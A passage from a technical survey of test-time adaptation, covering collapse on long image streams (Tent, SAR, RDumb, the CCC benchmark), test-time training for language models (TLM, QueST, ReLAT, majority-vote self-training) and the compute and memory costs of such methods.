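The choice of teacher hardly mattered on one pass through the data, but on the long streams, whether the method worked depended on it. The frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't get worse when the student gets worse. With the contrastive objective, the student even became clearly more accurate than its teacher.

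Freezing the teacher lowers accuracy when the averaged teacher is working well. The full CoTTA method, with batches of 64, reached 52.8% accuracy over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, and freezing its teacher reduced this to 35.4%. Sójka and colleagues argue that CoTTA might still have collapsed later, because its negative flip rate was rising steadily. In a separate test, a teacher that changed ten times more slowly than usual beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it by 100. It is therefore hard to choose between a slow teacher and a frozen one without knowing how long the stream will last.

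### SAR: flat minima and a recovery reset

SAR (Niu et al., 2023) combines an entropy filter with sharpness-aware minimisation. It moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the entropy most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the move. This favours flat regions of the loss, where one bad update does less damage. SAR also returns to the source weights when its predictions become extremely confident, which may mean it is approaching the zero-entropy solution.

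Nielen and colleagues tested Tent and SAR on images that mixed all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. With a vision transformer, Tent reduced accuracy from 39.8% to 33.1%, while SAR raised it to 53.7%. SAR also avoids collapse on long streams, but its gains there can be small. In Sójka and colleagues' test on CCC, it reached 22.3% accuracy, above the source model's 16.8% but below the 27.3% from recomputing only the normalisation statistics.

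On the hospital images, SAR's average accuracy matched the source model's to one decimal place for both networks that Nielen and colleagues tried. A method can avoid collapse by hardly adapting at all, so its stability needs to be considered alongside its accuracy gains.

### Streams dominated by a few classes

Most benchmarks shuffle their images, but a wildlife camera may photograph deer all morning. A batch of deer images distorts batch-normalisation statistics, and training on it can make the model predict "deer" too often. Collapse is also harder to detect in such a stream because, as Lim and colleagues point out, without labels you can't tell from skewed predictions alone whether the model has collapsed or the stream really contains mostly one class.

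Gong and colleagues designed NOTE for such streams in 2022. It keeps the stored normalisation statistics unless an image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. It also trains on a small memory of past images, balanced across the predicted classes, instead of on the latest batch. A long run of deer then can't fill the memory, provided the model classifies them as deer. If the model has already begun classifying everything as deer, balancing the predicted classes no longer balances the actual ones.

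LAME, which Boudiaf and colleagues proposed in the same year, doesn't change the model's weights. It adjusts the predicted probabilities within a batch so that images with similar features get similar predictions, while staying close to the model's original output. Because each adjustment applies only to its own batch, LAME can't cause forgetting or cumulative collapse. It works best when images with similar features belong to the same class, and it can't repair features that the shift has damaged.

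More recent methods vary a good deal in accuracy on these streams. Nielen and colleagues tested several on ImageNet-C with extremely imbalanced batches. With a group-normalised ResNet-50, the accuracy of ROID, the weight-mixing method, fell from 46.8% on shuffled images to 2.7% on the imbalanced stream, but with a vision transformer it rose from 64.6% to 86.4%. DSBR with the ResNet reached 46.8% on the imbalanced stream when it averaged its class shares over roughly 100 batches, and 38.2% when it averaged them over ten.

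A balanced memory isn't enough to keep a model stable indefinitely. RoTTA also uses one, but Sójka and colleagues found that it ended with 1.1% accuracy on CCC.

### RDumb and the CCC benchmark

By 2023, researchers had proposed several methods that they claimed prevented collapse, but they had mostly tested them on one pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions. Press, Schneider and colleagues thought this test was too short. The difficulty also jumped with each new corruption, which made a gradual decline hard to see.

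The Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark applies two corruptions to every image. One fades out in small steps while the other grows, then a third replaces the first, and so on. The severities are set to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 about the same throughout: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Finding these combinations of severities required evaluating more than 463 million corrupted images. Each run has 7.5 million images, and each difficulty level has nine runs with different speeds and orders. Since the images come from the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set, each photograph appears about 150 times per run, with different crops and corruptions.

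They compared existing methods with a deliberately simple one, RDumb, which runs ETA and restores the source weights every 1,000 steps. With batches of 64, it resets every 64,000 images, or about 117 times per run. The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Method | One pass through ImageNet-C (%) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
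| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Six of the seven earlier methods that take gradient steps did worse than the source model on CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard, including ETA and CoTTA, which had both looked successful on the shorter stream. Only EATA did better than the source model at every difficulty level. RDumb beat EATA at every level, though on CCC-Hard the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

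Comparing all of these methods with no adaptation somewhat overstates the benefit of their gradient updates, because recomputing the normalisation statistics alone adds 8.5 points on CCC-Easy and 10.6 on CCC-Medium. RDumb's gradient steps add another 6.7 and 11.0 points. These gains are worthwhile, and they come from the same updates that ruin ETA's accuracy when the model is never reset.

Regular resets work because adaptation is quick and decay is slow. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps, then declined more slowly than it had risen, so RDumb spends most of each 1,000-step cycle near its peak accuracy. Intervals of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps gave similar accuracy on four corruptions outside the main benchmark (46.0%, 46.7% and 46.4%). Accuracy fell to 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, which interrupts the initial improvement.

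RDumb's advantage was larger on a vision transformer. On CCC-Medium it reached 50.2%, while EATA fell to 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%. Resetting limits how long damage can last, but it doesn't guarantee that adaptation helps between resets. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the source model's 9.3%.

### Long streams since RDumb

Sójka and colleagues repeated the standard corruption sequences 20 times and also ran CCC. These results are for convolutional networks with batches of 64.

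| Method | CIFAR-10-C 20 times, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| New statistics only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Tent | 20.1 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| EATA | 61.6 | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| SAR | 79.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 26.3 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 18.8 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 23.6 |
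| RDumb | 81.1 | 41.7 | 37.0 |

No method was best on all three streams. RDumb, published three years earlier, had the highest average at this batch size across all five long streams in the study, 53.3%. With batches of ten, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had the highest average, 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for RDumb.

Freezing the teacher made collapse much rarer. Four teacher-student methods ended at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 tests, but in only three when their teachers were frozen. On CCC with batches of 64, however, all four frozen-teacher methods did worse than using new statistics alone, so their gradient steps still didn't help. Freezing also doesn't make a method safe at every learning rate. RoTTA with a frozen teacher reached 32.9% accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, but only 4.1% when the learning rate was ten times higher.

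Lim and colleagues reran many methods on CCC in a single codebase. For EATA, they got nearly the same accuracy as Press, Schneider and colleagues on CCC-Easy and a higher one on CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard, they got 0.8%, which is below the source model's accuracy, while Press, Schneider and colleagues got 8.7%, which is well above it. A difference in implementation can therefore determine whether a method counts as having collapsed.

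Their results also show some progress beyond fixed resets. The table compares RDumb with ROID and ASR, Lim and colleagues' method of triggered partial resets.

| Method | CCC-Easy, accuracy (%) | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Without resets, ROID beats RDumb at every level, though only slightly on the easier two. Adding ASR helps most on CCC-Hard. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small held-out part of CCC-Hard. They used the same settings on the other datasets, where ASR also did well but by smaller margins.

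The choice of network still matters. With a vision transformer, REM, an entropy-based method from 2025, had the highest accuracy on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, at 66.2% and 58.0%. On CCC-Hard, it averaged 11.0%, below the source model's 14.8%, and its accuracy varied by about ten points between runs. ROID with ASR scored 28.1% on CCC-Hard and varied by less than one point.

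## Language models: training on the prompt before answering

A language model comes with a loss that needs no label. In the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and a user's prompt is also a string of tokens. Nobody has to prepare a rotation branch or a decoder in advance. For a prompt x of T tokens, the loss is

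ℓ(x; θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}; θ),

and its exponential is the perplexity. If a model gives the three tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. If a few gradient steps raise the last two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.08, the perplexity falls to 5.

Prompts, like photographs, are subject to distribution shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided real conversations with OpenAI's models by date, user group and place, and fine-tuned smaller models on one part at a time. On prompts from a different part, these models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models fine-tuned on data from that part. The models they lost to had trained on responses as well as prompts, whereas test-time training has only the prompts.

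### Why a more predictable prompt may not bring a better answer

Training a language model on one prompt before it answers adds no information that the model lacked, since attention already gives it access to every token of the prompt while it answers. For example, one question in a set about farming is why cassava grown from stem cuttings matures faster than cassava grown from seed. Training on this question makes "cuttings" more likely after "stem", but it doesn't teach the model that a cutting has a head start, because the question doesn't contain that reason. Training might still help the model use what it already knows, and if the model keeps the update, it can carry the vocabulary and style of one prompt over to the next.

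Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that lowering the perplexity of the prompt does tend to improve the answer. As in Sun and colleagues' gradient theorem, this depends on whether the gradients for the prompt x and the correct answer y agree, so that the inner product

⟨∇log p(x), ∇log p(y | x)⟩

is positive. To check, Hu and colleagues computed it for 400 batches of 50 question–answer pairs, using Llama3.1-8B. It was zero or higher in 98.75% of the batches.

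This is good evidence for training on many questions, but much weaker evidence for training on one. If the inner products for single pairs were independent and normally distributed, and only 62% of them were positive, averages over 50 pairs would still be positive about 98.75% of the time. If one averages the gradients over a batch before taking the inner product, 2,450 of the 2,500 terms compare the question in one pair with the answer in another. The result would mostly show that training on some questions helps with the answers to others.

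### TLM: training on the most surprising prompts

The method that Hu and colleagues propose, TLM, minimises S(x)P(x; θ), where P is the prompt's perplexity and S is a weight:

S(x) = λP(x)/P₀ if P(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise.

They set λ to 0.1 and P₀ to e³, or about 20. A prompt with a perplexity of 15 gets no weight, one with a perplexity of 40 gets 0.2, and one with 80 gets 0.4. The gradient of the perplexity is itself the perplexity times the gradient of the log-perplexity. Above P₀, doubling a prompt's perplexity therefore makes the factor multiplying its log-perplexity gradient four times as large, before the optimiser rescales the step.

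EATA does the reverse and favours confident predictions, because it trains on the model's own guesses. A prompt's tokens, by contrast, are real data even when they are surprising, though a prompt full of typing errors is still poor training data. In practice the weighting matters little. Training on every prompt raised Llama3-8B's score on geography questions from 0.2450 to 0.3190, and adding the weighting raised it to 0.3212 while skipping 4.6% of the backward passes.

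TLM trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter on two of the matrices in each attention layer. Hu and colleagues tested it on four sets of 5,000 questions each. The table gives results for Llama3-8B, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

| Method | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.2450 | 0.0834 | 0.1265 | 0.2329 |
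| Tent | 0.0778 | 0.0067 | 0.0105 | 0.0372 |
| TLM, whole test set first | 0.3212 | 0.1319 | 0.2372 | 0.3242 |
| TLM, online | 0.2787 | 0.1579 | 0.1340 | 0.2455 |

For this comparison, Tent minimised the entropy of 80 tokens that the model generated in reply. A model can lower this entropy by repeating itself, because repetitive text is very predictable. Scores this close to zero suggest that the answers had become nearly useless. Tent did much less damage on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the same model's accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 76.1% without Tent.

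### Seeing the whole test set first

In TLM's main experiments, the model trains on all the questions in a test set before it answers any of them. This is closer to source-free domain adaptation than to test-time training on a single input. A service that worked this way would have to collect thousands of questions before answering any.

In the online runs, the model answers questions as they arrive and updates once every 100 questions. On Medicine, training on the whole set first raises the score from 0.1265 to 0.2372, while the online version raises it only to 0.1340, or 7% of that gain. The online version achieves 14% of the offline gain on Finance and 44% on Geography. On Agriculture, however, it scored higher than the offline version.

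The two settings also differ in how much the model trains. With an update every 100 questions, the online model gets about 50 updates, whereas the offline model trains with a batch size of one and makes over 4,700 backward passes. The online model may therefore lose some of the gain because it gets too few updates, rather than because it answers before seeing the later questions. More frequent updates might recover that part, though the Agriculture result suggests that more training isn't always better.

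### What the scores measure

The score in the table is ROUGE-Lsum, which is based on the words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It usually combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word answer that matches ten of them scores 0.5. A 200-word answer that matches 16 of them scores about 0.15, although it covers more of the reference.

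The reference answer to the cassava question is one sentence, but chat models often write several paragraphs. A model could raise its score a good deal by giving shorter answers, without knowing any more about farming. Training on short, plain questions might well shorten its answers.

A second metric, BERTScore, compares the two texts using another model's word vectors, so it depends less on exact wording. On Medicine it rose from 0.663 to 0.710, which supports TLM. On Agriculture it fell from 0.667 to 0.653, although single-word overlap rose from 0.090 to 0.148. The distribution shift is also not always clear. For example, the Finance set includes a request to put together an outfit for a Halloween party.

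Maths problems have one right answer, which avoids much of this difficulty. On GSM8K, TLM raised accuracy from 77.6% to 91.0% for Llama3.2-3B and from 76.1% to 80.7% for Llama3-8B, but by half a point or less for the other two models. Later tests on different models found smaller gains than those two. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) ran TLM on six models and found average gains of 0.2 to 1.7 points over seven maths benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, TLM reduced accuracy from 55.2% to 53.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 42.6% to 37.4% for Qwen3-8B.

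### Forgetting in language models

A language model that keeps its updates can forget general skills, as an image classifier can forget how to classify clean photographs. To test for this, Hu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on the four subject sets and then measured its accuracy on GSM8K. The model kept more of its maths ability when they updated only a LoRA adapter than when they updated every weight.

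This test is narrow, because a model could keep its arithmetic ability and still get worse at following instructions or writing in other languages. Hu and colleagues leave adapting a model to several subjects in turn for future work. Removing the adapter undoes any forgetting, but someone has to notice that the questions have changed and the adapter no longer suits them.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that test-time updates can also weaken the safeguards a model learned in training.

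### Practice problems written from the question

Some methods from 2026 adapt to one question at a time and then reset, so they can't cause lasting forgetting. QueST, the method that Song and colleagues propose, replaces the prompt's perplexity with a loss on problems that resemble the user's question:

1. The model reads the question and writes five similar problems, each with a solution.
2. It trains a LoRA adapter of rank 16 to predict the solutions. This takes ten gradient steps, or 40 for problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition.
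3. The adapted model answers the original question.
4. The program discards the adapter.

For example, given the task of simplifying (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), the model wrote the practice problem (9 − 4x) + (6x − 11). Nobody checks the solutions, so they are pseudo-labels, and a model that solves a type of problem incorrectly may train on its own errors.

QueST raised the average over the seven maths benchmarks by 5.8 to 7.2 points, depending on the model. Song and colleagues also measured its parts separately, using Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500:

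| Practice problems | LoRA update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 53.4 |
| Written without seeing the question | No | 58.0 |
| Written without seeing the question | Yes | 58.8 |
| Written from the question | No | 66.6 |
| Written from the question | Yes | 68.6 |

Most of the improvement comes without changing the weights. Practice problems written from the question add 13.2 points without an update, presumably because they serve as worked examples in the prompt. The gradient steps add another 2.0 points, or ten problems out of 500. This resembles the CLIP results, where selecting and averaging views accounted for nearly all the gain from test-time prompt tuning.

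More practice problems help, but with diminishing returns. Accuracy with the update was 57.8% with one problem, 68.6% with five and 70.4% with eight.

The starting scores in these experiments also look low. Qwen3-8B averaged 24.7% before adaptation, below the smaller Qwen3-4B (36.6%) and far below Qwen3-8B-Base (42.0%), which is the same model before its final stages of training. QueST raised Qwen3-8B to 31.4%, still well below the unadapted base version. All answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B ran without extended reasoning.

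On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 22.2% without QueST and 47.0% with it. The score without QueST is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Practice problems with finished solutions could fix this without improving its ability to answer science questions.

Song and colleagues describe two ways the method fails. In one, the practice problems copy only the surface features of the question. For example, one MATH500 problem involves counting the different values an expression can take when parentheses are inserted. The model wrote five nearly identical problems with different numbers. These gave it no practice in listing the cases systematically, and it again answered 2 instead of 4.

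In the other failure, the model had to find the angle between two vectors, each of length 3√6. It multiplied the lengths and got 18 instead of 54, which made the cosine −1.5. It rejected this value as impossible, but repeated the mistake each time it started again, and finally answered 180 degrees. The correct cosine is −0.5 and the angle is 120 degrees. Its practice solutions had demonstrated complete calculations but not how to find an error in one.

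### Reconstructing the question from latent reasoning

Language models usually reason by writing out their steps. In latent reasoning, a model instead feeds vectors back into itself without turning them into words. This can use fewer tokens, but nobody can read the vectors to see whether they have lost one of the problem's conditions. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* If the vectors represent the question faithfully, the model should be able to reconstruct the question from them.

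Their method, ReLAT, turns this check into a loss. The model reads the question and produces 16 latent vectors. Each is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities it predicts. Choosing one token would block the gradient, but an average lets it pass through. The model then predicts the question's tokens q₁, q₂ and so on from the latent vectors E, with the loss

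−Σ log p(q_k | E, q₁, …, q_{k−1}).

ReLAT takes 16 gradient steps on a LoRA adapter to reduce this loss. It then answers the original question with the adapted model and resets the adapter.

Two details weaken the claim that reconstructing the question checks the model's reasoning. The model sees the earlier words of the question when it predicts each new one, so it can guess many words without using the latent vectors. In the published procedure, the model then generates the final answer from the question alone, without the latent vectors, so the reconstruction task can improve the answer only by changing the weights, as rotation prediction does for images.

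Yuan and colleagues compared ReLAT with direct reconstruction, which leaves out the latent vectors and trains the model on a single question with the ordinary next-token loss. This is in effect TLM with a reset and no weighting. The table also includes LatentMAS, which passes latent states between stages of reasoning without changing the model's weights.

| Model and method | AIME 2025, accuracy (%) | MedQA | GPQA-Diamond |
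|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no update | 43.3 | 47.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct reconstruction | 43.3 | 56.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, LatentMAS | 50.0 | 66.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReLAT | 56.7 | 67.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no update | 46.7 | 53.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct reconstruction | 50.0 | 67.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS | 53.3 | 75.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLAT | 63.3 | 74.0 | 48.0 |

The plain next-token loss gives mixed results. It helped on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 4.5 points. On AIME 2025, the smaller model did not improve and the larger one solved one more of the 30 problems. LatentMAS, which requires no training, did better in all six comparisons.

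ReLAT improved on LatentMAS in five of the six cases, but on MedQA and GPQA-Diamond the two were never more than 2.5 points apart. The large gains were on the AIME. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B answered 15 correctly without an update (50.0%), 17 with LatentMAS (56.7%) and 22 with ReLAT (73.3%).

That last figure depends heavily on the learning rate. ReLAT scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 at a rate of 0.00001, 73.3% at 0.00002, 60.0% at 0.00005 and 53.3% at 0.0001. The headline result comes from the best of these four rates, and choosing it requires labels. With only 30 problems, some of the difference between neighbouring rates may also be due to chance.

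The amount of reasoning a model is allowed can affect its accuracy more than either method does. In these experiments, Qwen3-4B solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems without adaptation, using up to 20,000 tokens per answer. Song and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens and did not use extended reasoning, and the same model solved 13.3% without adaptation and 20.0% with QueST.

### A majority vote as the reward

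A model can also use agreement among its own answers in place of the label. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues call this method self-rewarded training (SRT) in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Zuo and colleagues proposed a similar method, TTRL, for test-time use in the same year.

SRT samples 32 answers to a problem and takes the most common final result as the pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A reinforcement-learning step then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose 14 answers end in 204, ten end in 186 and the other eight are all different. The average reward is 14/32, or about 0.44, so the update favours answers ending in 204 with a strength of 0.56 and discourages the rest with a strength of 0.44, whether or not 204 is right.

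A model that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible reward, just as an image classifier can reach zero entropy by predicting the same class for every image. Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on other problems rose for the first 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, while its reward went up.

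The same method did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues used it at test time, training on the 30 unlabelled problems of AIME 2024 before answering them. Accuracy rose and then held steady. The model did settle on a single answer for nearly every problem, but this differs from the usual collapse because different problems can still have different answers. Once all 32 samples for a problem agree, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small test set reaches this point before the model learns to give every problem the same answer, whereas a large training set keeps supplying new problems on which to optimise agreement.

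Fixing the pseudo-labels in advance, using votes from the original model, also kept training stable on the larger datasets and gave similar accuracy. This matches the finding that a frozen teacher protects image models on long streams. Training only on the third of the problems with the highest agreement among the original model's answers also delayed the collapse.

### Comparison with plain voting

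A user who can sample 32 answers could take the most common one without changing the weights. Training on majority votes has to beat that baseline, and higher single-answer accuracy doesn't show that it does.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 45% of the time and each wrong answer at most 30% of the time. On a second problem, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A single sample is right 37.5% of the time, averaged over the two problems. Training until all samples agree on the majority answer raises accuracy to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. With enough samples, plain voting also reaches 50% without any training, so the updates have only stored the result of the vote in the weights. To do better than voting, training on some problems has to change the majority answer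 on others.

There is some evidence that training on one problem helps the model answer others. When Shafayat and colleagues took a vote over 32 answers both before and after test-time training, the trained model did better, and its advantage was greater on larger test sets. They describe the gains as "relatively limited". Both models had the same number of final votes, but the trained model had also generated 32 answers per problem at every training step and computed the gradients. If it went through the test set 20 times, it would have generated 640 answers to each problem before the final vote.

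Plain voting might not close the gap even with those extra samples. On the second problem above, more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. The same computation could instead go towards longer reasoning or a larger model, so comparing training with voting alone doesn't show whether training is the best use of that computation.

Song and colleagues report that QueST is more accurate than voting over as many as 64 answers while using far fewer tokens. Tokens are an imperfect measure here because QueST also trains the model, which voting does not. Its ten gradient steps, with four examples in each, pass 40 solutions forwards and backwards through the network, eight times as many as the model wrote. Much of QueST's advantage may come from the practice problems rather than the update. A closer test of the update would compare the full method with putting the practice problems in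 the prompt and voting over several answers, given the same processor time.

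## The cost in time and memory

An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass per prediction, in which the input goes through the network once. Test-time training adds forward passes to calculate the label-free loss and backward passes to calculate its gradients. Sun and colleagues put the slowdown of their rotation method at

2 × batch size × number of steps,

where the batch holds altered copies of one test image. With a batch of 32, for example, ten steps make a prediction 640 times as expensive.

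The 2 in this formula is right only if a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. It usually takes about twice as much, because each layer computes one set of gradients for its weights and another for its inputs, which the layer before it needs. The factor is then 3, and the example comes to 960. A frozen layer needs only the gradients for its inputs, so the factor is closer to 2 when the update changes only a small adapter.

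The masked-autoencoder method, TTT-MAE, needs even more compute. With 128 random masks per step and 20 steps, it processes 2,560 masked views for each prediction. The encoder processes only the visible quarter of each view, so its forward passes take about as much compute as encoding 640 whole images, or 1,920 with the backward passes included. The decoder is smaller, but according to *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* it processes all the patches of every view.

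These figures count arithmetic, not waiting time. An idle GPU can process 32 small images almost as quickly as one, so a single user might wait much less than 640 times as long. But a busy server has no spare capacity for the extra work.

The difference between added time and added computation is especially large for language models. Suppose a model reads a 200-token question and writes 4,000 tokens, using one forward pass per token written. Sixteen gradient steps on the question take about as long as 48 forward passes over it. If the GPU serves only this user, a pass over 200 tokens takes roughly as long as a pass that writes one token, because loading the weights takes most of the time in both. Training therefore adds only a little over 1% to the wait. But it adds 48 × 200 = 9,600 token computations to the 4,200 needed without training, which more than triples the total.

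### What has to fit in memory

Plain inference keeps the weights in memory and can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. An update also needs memory for gradients, optimiser state, and the activations kept from the forward pass for the backward pass. A method that resets the model needs a saved copy of whatever it changes.

The table shows this calculation for a language model with 8 billion parameters. It assumes mixed-precision training, which computes with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that very small updates don't round to zero. The optimiser is Adam, which keeps two 32-bit running averages for each parameter. The adapter has 20 million parameters, about as many as LoRA at rank 8 adds across all the model's large matrices.

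| Item (GB) | Plain inference | Updating every weight | Updating the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 16 | 16 | 16.04 |
| Gradients | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 32-bit copy of the trained weights | 0 | 32 | 0.08 |
| Adam's averages | 0 | 64 | 0.16 |
| Total before activations | 16 | 128 | 16.32 |

A saved copy of the source model adds another 16 GB to the middle column. The program can keep this copy outside the GPU, but then has to transfer 16 GB back after every prompt, which takes about 0.6 seconds at 25 GB per second. Resetting the adapter takes almost no time.

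Training only the adapter still requires storing activations, because gradients must pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapter matrices in the early ones. Suppose the model has 32 layers and stores 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers per token in each. At 16 bits per number, that is 4.2 MB per token, so a 4,000-token prompt needs about 17 GB, more than the weights. A standard remedy, gradient checkpointing, stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This reduces the 17 GB to about 1.6 GB but adds roughly one forward pass per step.

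### One set of weights per user

A server normally handles requests from many users in the same forward pass. The GPU loads each weight matrix once and applies it to everyone's tokens, which saves a lot of time because loading the weights often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Adapting to each request separately prevents this sharing. If 32 people use fully updated copies of the 8-billion-parameter model at once, the copies take up 512 GB, and the GPU has to load each person's matrices separately. With LoRA, the server can compute Wx for everyone together and then add each person's own B(Ax), and the 32 adapters take up about 1.3 GB. The small separate products still use the GPU less efficiently than one large product, and the server also has to schedule everyone's gradient steps.

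Online adaptation of one shared model avoids the problem, but one person's inputs can then change another person's answers.

### When the stream does not wait

Most published comparisons ignore how long a method takes. The benchmark supplies the next batch only when the method has finished adapting to the last one, so a method can take a minute per image without lowering its score. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead supplies images as fast as the unadapted model can classify them. A method that takes k times as long adapts only to every kth batch, and the most recently adapted model classifies the others.

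The measured value of k was 3 for Tent, 54 for MEMO and 810 for DDA, which uses a diffusion model to clean up each image. The table gives average error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for a ResNet-50. SHOT, a method from 2020, makes each prediction more confident while keeping the predictions overall spread across the classes.

| Method | Stream waits, error (%) | Stream runs on, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
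| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| New statistics only (AdaBN) | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 64.4 | 82.0 |

EATA had the lowest error either way, but SAR fell from second place to behind SHOT and Tent. CoTTA's advantage over new statistics alone shrank from 7.0 points to 0.5. MEMO and DDA lost almost all their benefit. A fast stream particularly hurts methods like these, which carry nothing over from one image to the next. The images they skip get the source model's prediction, whereas Tent's earlier updates still help with the batches it skips.

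The results depend on how fast images arrive. SAR did better than Tent when they arrived at an eighth of the model's speed or slower, but worse when they arrived at a quarter of the model's speed or faster. Skipping some updates can reduce overfitting. When Alfarra and colleagues ran all the corruptions in sequence without a reset, Tent and SHOT overfitted to the early ones if the stream paused while they adapted, and less so if they missed some of the updates. But RoTTA, which trains on a memory of past images, had an error of 26.5% on a class-imbalanced version of CIFAR-10-C when the stream paused and 49.0% when it didn't, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model.

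This test assumes that the device can run a second copy of the model while the first adapts. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) drop that assumption in *Tempora*. Their strictest test uses one model, and a batch that arrives while it is busy may get no prediction, which counts as a failure. They measured times on an RTX 4080 GPU, using a ResNet-50, batches of 64 and ImageNet-C at severity 5. NEO shifts the network's features back towards their usual centre without training, and CMF is the most accurate method in the comparison.

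| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Stream waits, accuracy (%) | Batches served at full speed (%) | Images classified correctly at full speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2 | 100.0 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1 | 100.0 | 22.1 |
| New statistics only (AdaBN) | 41.1 | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
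| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

The last column is the share of batches served multiplied by the accuracy on those batches. To match AdaBN in that column, SAR would need 149.5% accuracy on the batches it served, which is impossible. Tent's update took 56 ms, or about 1.4 forward passes. That is less than a full backward pass takes because most of the weights are frozen. SAR calculates two gradients per step, and its updates took 154 ms.

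Tent beats the unadapted model by about 20 points in Alfarra and colleagues' test but loses to it in this one, mostly because the two tests treat the batches it misses differently. A real system with one processor could skip an update instead of an image when it fell behind, so the last column is close to a worst case. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the methods ranked almost as they do on a stream that waits for them to finish (a correlation of 0.97, compared with −0.19 at full speed).

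Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions. Across 240 tests with various deadlines, delays and time budgets, it came first in only 29, and ETA came first in 103.

### Measurements on small devices

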